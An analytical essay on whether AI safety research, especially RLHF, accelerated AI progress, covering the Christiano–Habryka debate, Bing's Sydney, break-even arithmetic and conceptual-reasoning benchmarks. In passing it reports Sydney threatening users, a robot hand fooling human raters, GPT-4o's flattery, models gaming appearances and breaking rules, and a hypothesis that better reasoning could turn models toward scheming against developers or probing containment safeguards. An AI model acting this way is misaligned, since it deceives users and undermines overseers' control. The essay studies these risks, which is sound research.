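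Christiano doesn't think the work gave AI companies much that they would otherwise have lacked. He thinks RLHF was going to happen sooner or later because businesses want models that do what people ask. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, also co-developed PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Christiano thought Schulman would have built the same thing or something equally good without the alignment team's work.

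Christiano also argued that RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success, and that supervised training, in which a model imitates good dialogues, would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI already offered text-davinci-002, a model trained to imitate answers that people rated highly. Its successor, text-davinci-003, used RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. He thought ChatGPT took off because it was built for conversation and easy to use, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

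Christiano conceded one substantial mistake. He had expected the more advanced methods, such as debate and breaking a task into parts, to start giving interesting results with models about the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by a factor of about 100. In his view, the best argument that the early work achieved little was that most of the follow-up research didn't work well on GPT-3, so alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to build RLHF and spent the time on methods suited to small models.

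Christiano also warned against treating progress on RLHF as progress on alignment. Someone who improves RLHF should be able to say which important failure the improvement addresses. By this standard, a project that only makes a chatbot more pleasant to use is product development. He was most interested in rare but very costly failures, in tasks where human judges can't tell whether an answer is right, and in cases where a model seems to have information that it leaves out of its answers. He also wanted researchers to deliberately produce small examples of the failures they fear, for instance by training a weak model under a weak supervisor and seeing whether it learns to overpower the supervisor.

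### Habryka's case

Habryka was surprised to read that RLHF hardly mattered commercially so soon after ChatGPT's success. His argument, in the comments under Christiano's post, had three steps:

1. ChatGPT started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Habryka guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities.
2. Most of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF, since this was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He later put RLHF's share at 50 percent or more.
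3. Nobody else was about to do the same. A long time had passed since GPT-3, and the only other AI company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

Habryka added that he had been saying for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI, and that people who defended the research had told him it wouldn't. He recalled Christiano arguing that if RLHF were so valuable commercially, people who wanted more capable AI would already be working on it, though Habryka said he might be misremembering the details.

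The second step is too strong. ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI finished training in early 2022 and was considerably more capable than the original GPT-3. A user who had worked with OpenAI's models almost daily for a year said the big improvement came with text-davinci-002, before RLHF. But another user had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and, on the day ChatGPT came out, thought it was clearly better. According to *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Leike and Schulman thought ChatGPT was easier to use and better aligned than OpenAI's earlier models, but not much more capable. If so, Christiano and Habryka had each identified part of the reason for its success.

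The third step is stronger than Habryka made it because competitors had even longer to act than he said. About two and a half years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, not a year and a half. But DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, in September 2022, which weakens the step by showing that a second large company was interested. Sparrow does not show that DeepMind would have invented the method independently, because Irving had moved there by then and helped lead the project.

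Habryka worried about the race at least as much as about the money. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the companies then leading the field, and that governments would find AI harder to regulate once both were committed to it. One reader replied that very large companies often welcome regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to support regulation.

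### How far apart they were

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure unreasonable. Many other things had also affected investment in AI, including OpenAI's existence, GPT-3 and Microsoft's willingness to spend. He thought that if each of them got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would be far more than the amount by which investment could have varied.

They were thinking of different totals. Habryka meant all investment in AI worldwide, which he guessed at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He thought this could easily be 50 percent higher or lower, and that about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. The half that depended on products came to $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of it. Christiano answered that $10 billion was only 2 to 5 percent of total investment, and that he could probably agree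 to that.

He also withdrew part of his objection, because many causes can each have a large effect without the sum becoming absurdly large. If 100 independent causes each push investment up or down by $10 billion, some of them cancel out, so the total typically varies by about $100 billion (10 × √100), not $1 trillion.

Christiano then guessed that a 2 to 5 percent increase in total investment would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Allowing for other effects, he estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated about 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as effective at speeding up AGI as the average dollar invested in AI, because more of it would go to companies directly trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks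 by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense, which raised his average further.

Habryka said the two estimates weren't enormously far apart. But both are about releasing ChatGPT, and the dispute is about RLHF, so applying them to the dispute requires estimating how much of ChatGPT's effect came from RLHF. Habryka said at least half. Christiano gave no percentage, but his argument implies a small one, so the table uses 10 percent as an illustration.

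| Speed-up from releasing ChatGPT | Due to RLHF, if its share is 10% | Due to RLHF, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Less than a day | 3.5 days |
| 4 weeks | About 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 8 weeks | About 6 days | 4 weeks |
| 16 weeks | About 11 days | 8 weeks |

On these assumptions, Christiano's view implies that RLHF brought powerful AI closer by at most three days, and Habryka's implies at least four weeks. Although they nearly agreed about ChatGPT, their estimates of RLHF's effect still differed by a factor of about ten or more.

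The smaller figure fits what Christiano later wrote about his own influence. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over that period, or a few days in total. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top ten. All these numbers are guesses by two people who know the field well, and no existing data could narrow them much.

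OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT was also separate from the research behind it. Christiano thought it was reasonable to see the release as very destructive. Anthropic had trained a similar assistant earlier and used it for research without attracting much attention. This shows that a company can study RLHF without starting a race, but researchers who publish a method can't control which companies use it or how.

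### What Bing's Sydney showed

Microsoft apparently trained Sydney, the Bing chatbot that threatened users after its launch in February 2023, without RLHF. Sydney was therefore a rare example of what a company would have sold if RLHF hadn't been available.

The evidence about Sydney's training is indirect. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4. When Microsoft publicly explained how it made the chatbot safe, it described simulated conversations, automatic classification of harmful ones and further fine-tuning, but not RLHF. Sydney also tended to repeat itself, as models without RLHF often do. Microsoft launched it about ten weeks after ChatGPT, which left little time to build a complicated training system.

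Habryka thought Sydney had settled the argument in his favor. Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, he wrote, and the result was "economically unviable." Another commenter replied that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly. Text-davinci-002 and an early version of Google's LaMDA were also trained without RLHF, but they didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training alone, Sydney would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

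A model that learns by imitation can be expected to have the kind of trouble Sydney had, because it sees only conversations that other people wrote. If it says something odd, the conversation is no longer like any of those, and its next reply may be odder still. RLHF scores the model's own replies, so the model gets practice in avoiding its own mistakes. Microsoft responded to Sydney's behavior by limiting conversation length, which makes sense if errors build up from one reply to the next.

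This may also explain why Christiano saw only modest differences between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. One commenter suggested that supervised training and RLHF produce about equally good answers, but that RLHF is much better at preventing very bad ones. That hardly matters to someone who asks for five drafts and keeps the best, but a large company with a reputation to protect may be unable to release a product if its worst answers are bad enough.

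But Sydney differed from ChatGPT in several other ways. It used a more powerful model, Microsoft trained it in a hurry, and it could search the web, where users posted text designed to influence it. Any of these could have contributed to its behavior, so the comparison can't show how much of that behavior was due to the lack of RLHF.

The InstructGPT experiment is a cleaner test because the models the contractors compared had the same starting point. The version trained only by imitation lost about 73 percent of the time, which is hard to describe as nearly as good. However, it had learned from only about 13,000 prompts, and a company that couldn't use RLHF would presumably have paid for many more examples. More examples would not have solved every problem because, as OpenAI explained, the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what a human trainer knows. A model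 that copies a trainer's confident answer about an obscure subject may learn to sound confident about things it doesn't know.

Christiano probably underestimated how much RLHF helped, especially in preventing embarrassing failures. But the Sydney case weakens Habryka's conclusion. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the chatbot needed more training, and Microsoft released it anyway. Without RLHF, companies might have released more chatbots like Sydney instead of waiting. That would have slowed the commercial boom somewhat, but the products would have behaved worse.

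### Whether RLHF could be both inevitable and important

Christiano said that others would have built RLHF anyway, and also that developing it was valuable. Habryka complained that defenders of the research often made both claims. Another critic argued that if RLHF would have happened anyway, alignment researchers achieved nothing by developing it, and that if it wouldn't have, they are responsible for the harm.

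The argument that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway applies to its benefits as well as its harms, so anyone who uses it to discount the harms must discount the benefits too. If another team would have produced RLHF at the same time, its inventors deserve neither credit for safer models nor blame for the arms race. If they brought it forward by two years, they are responsible for two years of both the benefits and the harms.

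Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering makes things happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. If a method is "inevitable" in the sense that it will arrive eventually, the people who made it arrive early may still have made an important contribution. They made none if it would have arrived at the same time and in the same way without them. He also pointed out that a method with some harmful effects may still do more good than harm.

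His better answer depends on timing. OpenAI's researchers began working on RLHF before it had much commercial value, and he thought companies would have developed it once it did. Suppose, with invented dates, that alignment researchers had a working method in 2019, that it became profitable in 2022, and that others would have produced it in 2023. The researchers then gained four years to study it and build on it, while industry gained only one extra year of commercial use. In this case, the fact that others would have developed the method reduces the harm from its commercial use more than it reduces the benefit to research.

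This defense depends on those early years having been productive, and Christiano's own concession suggests that much of the time was not. The debate and task-splitting methods that RLHF was supposed to make possible didn't work well until models were much larger. Researchers did gain experience and early evidence of RLHF's faults, such as over-optimization in the summary experiments. But if the most important follow-up work could begin only around 2022, safety's head start was closer to one year than four, and so not much longer than industry's.

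It is uncertain whether others would have developed RLHF by 2023. The basic idea was already more than five years old in 2017, and other groups had used human feedback to improve translation and dialogue systems, which suggests that they would have. Habryka doubted that Schulman was a good example of someone who would have developed it anyway, since Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if colleagues had argued that it would speed up AI. Christiano thought Schulman simply wanted to make useful things.

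Companies copied the method quickly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat among the models developed with it by mid-2023. There was clearly demand, but these companies had a published method to follow and a famous product to imitate, so their speed is weak evidence of how long they would have taken without either.

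### What has happened to RLHF since

Developers still use RLHF in training, but it now mainly affects style, as Lambert notes, and is no longer the main source of new capabilities. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length from rewards for correct answers, without human ratings.

Developers also found simpler ways to use human judgments. Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, trains a model on people's choices between answers without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. AI systems now do some of the rating that people used to do. Both developments support Christiano's view that the exact technique was replaceable. However, the central idea that the alignment researchers scaled up, asking which of two answers is better, has lasted.

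RLHF may also have contributed to later training in a way that neither man took into account in 2023. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming works much like RLHF, except that a program checks the answer instead of a reward model scoring it. Teams that had learned to run reinforcement learning on large language models for RLHF had a head start when they began using it to improve reasoning. If that head start was significant, Christiano's estimate of a few days is too low, though companies with so much to gain would surely have learned how to do this before long.

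RLHF made models much better behaved in ordinary use, but it has limits that more data won't remove. Casper and colleagues separated the problems that better methods could fix from those that require something other than RLHF. Careless or unrepresentative raters are among the fixable problems. For example, InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73 percent of the time, and developers can improve on that with better instructions or more raters per answer.

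More fundamentally, people can't reliably judge difficult work. In one experiment, people checking summaries written by a model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. Raters can also be misled. When researchers used human feedback to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, the hand learned to place itself between the object and the viewer, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. More capable models have more ways to get approval without doing the task well.

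Flattery is the most familiar example in today's chatbots. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it praised users excessively and agreed with bad ideas. The company said one cause was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the training that limited flattery. More recently, Greenblatt complained that AI systems are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it well. This is what one would expect if raters reward appearances, although rewards from imperfect automatic checks could have the same effect.

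Christiano expected roughly these failures when he began. As he had hoped, researchers can now study them in widely used products, but the remedies he wanted to build on top of RLHF have progressed more slowly than the models.

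## How to weigh a safety gain against faster AI progress

Even if Christiano and Habryka had agreed on how many days sooner powerful AI would arrive because of RLHF, they would still have had to decide how much safety those days were worth. A safety project that speeds up AI can still be a good idea, but only if the safety it adds outweighs the time lost.

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general approach to such choices called "differential technological development." He doubted that people could permanently block a profitable technology, but thought they could affect how quickly technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. With nanotechnology, for example, he wanted defenses in place before many independent powers could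 use it to attack. In AI, differential progress means advancing safety faster than dangerous capabilities, so that the gap between them narrows.

### The break-even rule

A project that advances both safety and capabilities does more good than harm if:

months of safety progress > C × months of capabilities progress

A month of safety progress is what the whole safety field achieves in a month, and a month of capabilities progress brings dangerous AI a month closer. C is the number of months of safety progress needed to make up for one month of capabilities progress. Suppose a project advances safety by six months but brings dangerous AI two weeks closer. If C is 10, making up for those two weeks takes about five months of safety progress, so the project is a net gain of about one month. If C is 20, it takes about ten months, and the project does more harm than good.

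C is probably greater than 1 because faster AI progress leaves less time for every kind of preparation, including writing laws, securing data centers and working out how countries could check each other's AI projects. If safety research is one of ten equally valuable kinds of preparation, C is about 10. C rises as more of the world starts preparing.

Some people prefer projects with the highest ratio of safety to capabilities. This can lead them to choose a project that produces one unit of safety progress and no capabilities over one that produces ten units of safety and one of capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika's strict rule, under which researchers avoid advancing general capabilities at all, leads to the same choice. If a unit means the result of a given amount of labor, the second project is usually much better, because capabilities research is a far larger field and one unit moves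 it forward by much less time than one unit moves safety research.

A defender of the strict rule replied that what makes a project good may differ from the best rule for choosing projects. Researchers are uncertain, their companies compete, and capabilities work brings rewards, so a researcher who is free to estimate C will tend to approve whatever she already wanted to do. One reader made a similar complaint about *A note about differential technological development*, in which Soares described his 25-year projects, arguing that most of the ways research could help alignment haven't happened yet, so people can argue for almost any conclusion. Researchers therefore have good reason to write their estimates down where others can dispute them.

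### An estimate with three numbers

A commenter gave such an estimate under *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 essay by people at the AI safety company Conjecture. The commenter wanted AI development to go more slowly, but thought that unintended effects on capabilities should rarely decide which safety project to choose. The estimate uses three numbers:

- A is the share of all AI researchers who work on safety, perhaps 1 or 10 percent.
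- B is how much their work speeds up capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The commenter guessed 10 percent.
- C is how much worse a month of acceleration is than a month of safety progress is good. The commenter guessed 10 and considered this cautious.

The harm from the side effects, as a share of the benefit, is then A × B × C. Over a year, safety researchers produce 12 months of safety progress. If they make up 10 percent of AI researchers and are a tenth as effective at advancing capabilities as they could be, they speed up capabilities by about 1 percent, or 0.12 months. Multiplying by C gives a loss of 1.2 months of safety progress, a tenth of the benefit. If they make up only 1 percent of researchers, the loss is a hundredth of the benefit. The ratio is the same for one average researcher as for the whole field, because the harm and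 the benefit shrink in proportion.

The commenter's final estimate was about 1 percent, partly because researchers cause less than a third of the acceleration. The rest comes from things like more computing power, experience with products and newly trained engineers.

| A | B | C | Cost as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
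| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

Safety work stops being worthwhile when the last column passes 100 percent. With the other values in the second row unchanged, B or C would have to be more than ten times as large as the commenter guessed for that to happen. The commenter thought people disagreed mainly about B, because many in the safety community seem to put it at about 100 percent, or even 1,000 percent for good alignment work.

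A participant in a related discussion defended a high B because, they argued, people who worry about AI safety have unusually valuable ideas, such as RLHF. The reply was that most of these people's clever ideas have made little difference, because AI has advanced mainly through spending more on larger models. On this view, people concerned about safety sped up AI mostly by deliberately building GPT-3, not through the side effects of safety research.

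The average value of B can also hide a few very harmful projects. Suppose B is 1 percent for 99 projects out of 100 and 1,000 percent for the other. The average is about 11 percent, close to the commenter's guess. With A at 10 percent and C at 10, each of the 99 does harm equal to 1 percent of its benefit, while the exception does harm equal to ten times its benefit. So the estimate is a good argument against worrying about every safety project, but not against looking for the exceptions.

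RLHF may have been an exception. Habryka's figures imply that it sped up AI progress by at least four weeks, which would take at least 40 weeks of safety progress to offset if C is 10. Christiano's view implies a speed-up of three days or less, which would take at most a month of safety progress to offset. But C was probably lower when researchers developed RLHF, because faster AI progress would have interrupted less preparation.

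The same arithmetic applies to training people, some of whom will work on capabilities. One average safety researcher makes up for 1/(A × C) people who work on capabilities directly. If C is 10, that is ten people when A is 1 percent and one when A is 10 percent. Someone from the training program MATS guessed that the true figure was closer to 100, though ten wasn't crazy. About eight MATS alumni work in safety for every one who works in capabilities, so the program looks worthwhile by any of these figures. But the same person added that people could loosely count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as results of earlier efforts to get people working on risks from AI. If so, those efforts have probably done much more harm than good so far.

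Two kinds of critic will reject the estimate whatever the value of B. Those who agree with Soares that alignment depends on long sequences of research will want a much larger C, since extra researchers can't replace lost time. Others think most apparent safety progress isn't real. If only a twentieth of it reduces the danger, a harm that seemed to cancel 10 percent of the benefit would cancel 200 percent. The commenter thought this belief was the most common reason for calling safety work harmful, and that critics who hold it should say so directly, because work that doesn't help isn't worth doing even without side effects.

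Avoiding side effects also slows safety progress. Suppose there are ten equally important safety topics with 100 researchers each, and that progress on a topic grows with the square root of the number of people working on it. If researchers abandon three topics and move to the other seven, total progress falls by about 16 percent. That is more safety progress than they would lose to side effects in the first two rows of the table. If those 300 researchers left the field instead, progress would fall by 30 percent.

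### The case for a higher bar

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is mainly about researchers who advance capabilities on purpose because they expect this to help alignment. For them B is around 100 percent, so the estimate above does little to justify their work. The essay argues that anyone who thinks unaligned AI has more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe should require overwhelming evidence before speeding up public progress.

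One reason to demand such strong evidence is that capabilities work attracts investment, prestige and publications, so people will find arguments for it faster than arguments against it. Another is that one group can act without anyone else's agreement. If ten groups consider the same harmful project and each has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead.

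Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who had worked at DeepMind, answered that alignment researchers face different incentives. Many are uncomfortable contributing to a danger that could end humanity, and their colleagues respect safety work more than capabilities work. Companies that sell AI presumably face incentives closer to those the essay describes.

The essay also warns that small advances compound. Its graph shows that a slight early improvement can bring the first lethal AI much closer. Shah pointed out that the graph's "slight" improvement was a third to a half of the progress remaining before catastrophe.

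He also thought compounding added nothing to the argument. If capabilities grow exponentially, a discovery that makes AI 1 percent better keeps it 1 percent better than it would have been. If capabilities double every six months, the rest of the field would have made that 1 percent of progress in about two and a half days, so every later milestone arrives about two and a half days sooner, whether it is one year away or ten.

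The essay's authors replied that an extra $2 billion of investment growing at 20 percent a year becomes far more than $2 billion after ten years. It grows to about $12 billion, but its share of the total stays the same if all other investment grows at the same rate. Shah's conclusion holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is, but it fails if a discovery also attracts people and money that would not otherwise have gone into AI. The authors were worried about this effect, among others.

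### Time lost now and time regained later

Some people defend deliberate acceleration as a way to reduce a capability overhang, the gap between what existing models could do and what people have so far got them to do. A large overhang might close suddenly and surprise everyone. The essay argued in response that nobody can separate closing an overhang from discovering new capabilities. According to the essay, a small circle of people around *AI Dungeon*, a text-based game, had known about step-by-step prompting for years, and AI advanced more slowly until the idea spread. A critic replied that the technique became popular around the time models were good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had almost no effect.

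The same critic argued that faster progress now leads to slower progress later. Making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI only half a year closer, because it still takes time to build chip factories, train engineers and develop products. The world would lose a year of preparation now and regain half a year just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have more realistic systems to study and governments take the danger more seriously.

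If a year near the end is worth v times as much as a year now, the net loss, measured in today's years, is:

Net loss = 1 − 0.5v

When v is 1, the world loses half a year. When v is 2, it breaks even, and when v is 4, it gains the equivalent of a year. The critic thought v could be high, since most safety work in 2023 was probably less than a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. Even so, the critic guessed that faster progress became harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3. The essay put the change at about GPT-2 and suggested that without GPT-2 and GPT-3, researchers might have taken a different path, perhaps towards smaller and more specialized systems.

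This defense is much weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023. If AI that can replace the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, there is hardly any time left to regain what was lost. Speeding up AI now mostly shortens the final period before such AI arrives.

Companies can also choose where the resources for safety research come from, which affects how quickly AI advances. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In this model, taking computing power from capabilities research delays powerful AI, while taking it from customers doesn't change when powerful AI arrives. In one case, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the company goes ahead at full speed. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly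 early on, lowers that chance to 51 percent. In a less dangerous case, the same shift lowers it from 25 to 14 percent.

Gan also found that a company loses little by committing a fixed share of its computing power to safety research before it knows how well that research will work, unless the research also advances capabilities. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. But they suggest that a company willing to accept worse service for its customers could greatly reduce the risk without changing how quickly it develops more powerful AI.

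### Improving philosophical reasoning first

In 2026 the debate turned to whether safety researchers should deliberately make AI better at certain kinds of thinking, such as conceptual reasoning, so that it can help with alignment. Conceptual reasoning deals with questions where people have little evidence and no practical way to check the answer, so they have to rely on argument. Examples include much of philosophy and predicting how a superintelligence would behave.

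*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) sets out the case for improving AI's conceptual reasoning. Once AI can reduce risks as well as human experts can, it might do far more of that work than people do. It therefore matters a lot whether AI becomes good at reducing risks before it acquires dangerous capabilities. Training mostly improves skills that developers can test, so conceptual reasoning may fall behind unless somebody works on it separately.

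Their index combines three tests. In the first, called LMCA, models judge how good an argument against a philosophical or strategic position is, and the researchers compare the models' ratings with those of human experts. The second, ACCoRD, checks consistency. For example, a model shouldn't say that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. The third, DTBench, has 407 questions about decisions in which someone can predict what the model will do or the model is dealing with copies of itself. The overall score is:

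Index = 0.6 × LMCA + 0.2 × ACCoRD + 0.2 × DTBench

Cooper and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because experts disagree to some extent. Full marks on the other tests would bring the total to 91, the highest realistic score. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6.

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives an example of how such reasoning could matter for safety. An advanced AI that wants to avoid manipulating people will have to decide what counts as manipulation in situations too complicated for them to understand. It can't always ask them, because it may know that one way of phrasing the question will get a yes and another a no. But Carlsmith points out that an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to know that people object to lying about its motives or killing everyone.

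### Whether the skill can improve by itself

A critic of these proposals argued that the same weaknesses limit AI in both alignment and capabilities research. Models reason badly about messy questions and are unreliable when nobody can check their answers, so fixing these weaknesses would also help them design new kinds of AI. The critic also worried that others would reuse the training techniques for different purposes, as developers had done with step-by-step prompting.

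A researcher who works on making models better at philosophy replied that training on one kind of task usually doesn't generalize far unless the training is very large. People who work on capabilities often told him that the philosophy datasets he proposed wouldn't help much because the material was too different from what customers want. He accepted that step-by-step reasoning was an exception and that new techniques often spread, so he preferred to build datasets and tests for philosophy and to adapt existing techniques to it.

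He also denied that training AI on philosophy is a good way to make it more creative at capabilities research. On tasks with checkable answers, a developer can generate a billion attempts and reward the one with a clever new idea. In philosophy, nobody could reliably identify that attempt, so training would be more likely to reward mistakes that look impressive.

The index provides some evidence for both sides. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024 as models have become generally more capable, which suggests that much of the skill comes with ordinary progress. But at some companies, the model that did best on many other tests, such as Claude Fable 5, was not the company's best on the index. Neither observation shows how training on philosophy would affect a model's ability to do capabilities research. To find out, researchers would have to measure that ability before and after such training.

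The steady rise also affects how much outsiders can contribute. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to approach the limit on LMCA in about a year. If so, a project that reaches the same level six months early gains only six months of better reasoning, because AI would have acquired the skill anyway. Carlsmith similarly expects advanced AI to become good at philosophy eventually without special effort, although getting there sooner might matter.

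### The redundancy argument

The critic also thought that supporters' claims were inconsistent. Supporters say that making AI better at conceptual reasoning is very tractable, and they can't deny that this skill overlaps with ordinary capabilities. Yet they also say their work will hardly advance those capabilities, because companies have already found all the easy improvements. The critic argued that if easy improvements remain in conceptual reasoning, the overlap means that some should remain in capabilities too.

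The researcher answered with an analogy. Suppose one of the few living speakers of Ainu, a language from northern Japan, wants AI to speak it well. She could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu, even though that skill overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English. She couldn't improve their English much, because companies have already put enormous effort into it.

The three claims can all be true if they apply to different parts of the skill. One part is general reasoning, which helps with both philosophy and capabilities research and which companies are already improving as fast as they can. The other is specific to philosophy, and almost nobody is working on it. A small team can make rapid progress on the philosophy-specific part while adding almost nothing to general reasoning.

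Suppose that 10,000 people work on general reasoning, 20 work on philosophical reasoning, and a new team of ten joins the smaller group. If progress is proportional to the number of people, the team speeds up philosophical reasoning by half, or six extra months of progress each year. Even if the team's work helped general reasoning as much as direct work would, it would speed up general reasoning by only a thousandth, or about nine hours a year. With C at 10, less than four days of safety progress would offset those nine hours. The project would be worthwhile if the six extra months of progress in philosophical reasoning advanced safety as a whole by even a week.

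Whether the Ainu analogy applies to philosophy depends on why models do badly at it. The analogy holds if they lack specific examples and feedback, just as the model lacks the words and grammar that the Ainu speaker supplies. But if they lack a general ability to reason about questions without clear answers, a team that found out how to teach it would have made the kind of discovery that companies want. The researcher said he could often improve models a lot on narrow philosophical tasks just by changing the prompt. This suggests that they already have much of the ability, but step-by-step reasoning also began as a change to the prompt.

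Redundancy is also a reason to avoid work on general capabilities. The researcher thought it was the best argument against making AI better at the engineering side of alignment research, stronger than the concern that this would speed up AI. Companies already work so hard on engineering skills that outsiders would probably achieve very little, and they would do more good elsewhere. People who avoid duplicating the companies' work will also avoid many projects that might speed up AI.

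Like the argument about RLHF, this one is weaker for new ideas than for routine effort. Ten people add little to the work of 10,000 on average, but they might find something the others missed. The critic said the proposals would be more convincing with examples of people improving a narrow skill without any general mechanism that others could reuse.

### Time, trust and skill

The critic's other objections would matter even if conceptual reasoning could improve separately. Faster AI progress leaves less time for work such as arranging a pause or developing ways to verify that countries are keeping to an agreement. Better AI might not make up for the lost time. The critic doubted that having AI from six months in the future would make it much easier for people lobbying Congress to get laws passed, whereas AI companies would find such models very useful.

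Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, has proposed making AI better at strategy so that it could help arrange a pause. The critic thought that companies opposed to a pause would have better models and more computing power to argue against it. The researcher replied that an AI good at judging *whether* the world needs a pause would help whoever was right. This is a reasonable answer if people listen to the AI's judgment, but a company could train or prompt its models to argue for what it wanted.

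Supporters can argue that better AI makes up for the lost time by adding labor. Carlsmith, who considers automated alignment research very important, writes in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI does most or all of the alignment work, the amount of time it has still matters. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it debated how to divide money and effort between those two aims and ended up agreeing on much more than they had at the start.

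The critic thought trust, rather than skill, would limit the hand-off of alignment research to AI. People would need models that are both good at the research and honest about their results. Research skill will probably improve as models become more capable, but developers still can't reliably stop models from flattering users or breaking the rules set for them. Carlsmith likewise worries more about whether AI will be disposed to do philosophy in ways people would endorse than about whether it will be able to.

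Suppose a piece of AI research is useful only if it is both competent and honest. If 60 percent of the work is competent and 20 percent is honest, and the two are independent, then 12 percent is useful. Raising competence by 10 points increases this to 14 percent, while raising honesty by 10 points increases it to 18 percent. If the percentages were reversed, improving competence would help more.

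The researcher answered that today's models are honest enough that greater skill makes them more useful. For example, he said Claude Opus 5.5 helps far more with alignment experiments than Opus 4.1 did. This is good evidence for his claim about work that people can check by experiment, but weaker evidence about conceptual work, where people can't easily tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one.

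### Skills that nobody else is training

The researcher was more worried about skills that would help an AI take over but that companies have little reason to improve, such as finding flaws in the safeguards people use to contain an untrustworthy AI. Outsiders could make models much better at this because nobody else is trying. The redundancy argument doesn't apply here, since a small team working in a neglected area can do a lot of harm as well as achieve a lot.

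Conceptual reasoning may itself be such a skill. In *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, williawa (2026) argues that current AI is safe in large part because it is weak at conceptual reasoning. On this view, today's models are already somewhat misaligned but don't think clearly enough about their aims to form consistent plans against their developers. Improving their conceptual reasoning could turn this vague misalignment into scheming before the models become much more useful for other safety work. Supporters of the project accept that this danger matters much more than any effect on how soon powerful AI arrives, but they expect the safety benefit to outweigh the danger.

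The break-even rule therefore has to include the time until dangerous AI, not just the time until AI with better general capabilities. Suppose improved conceptual reasoning advances safety by three months and has no effect on general capabilities. If it also makes AI start to scheme a month sooner, then with C at 10, that lost month is equivalent to losing ten months of safety progress.

Jurkovic and colleagues found that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. This makes williawa's argument more plausible, but Jurkovic and colleagues didn't single out conceptual reasoning. Researchers could test the argument more directly by training two copies of a deliberately misaligned model, giving one extra practice in philosophy, and comparing how often each forms and hides a harmful plan. If the extra practice made scheming more common, the case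 for improving conceptual reasoning first would be much weaker, even if doing so did little to help companies build more capable AI.

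## When partly safe AI is more dangerous because more of it is used

Safety work can increase danger even if it doesn't make AI more capable. Visible faults sometimes keep a company from releasing a system or customers from buying it. If researchers fix those faults but leave more serious ones, people may use a dangerous system they would otherwise have avoided.

### The deployment effect

The risk from a system is the chance that somebody deploys it, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if they do:

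Total risk = P(deployment) × P(catastrophe if deployed)

Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of being deployed and a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if deployed. The total risk is 2 percent. Safety researchers then halve the chance of catastrophe if deployed to 10 percent, which reassures the company so much that the chance of deployment rises to 50 percent. The total risk is now 5 percent, two and a half times what it was before the safety work.

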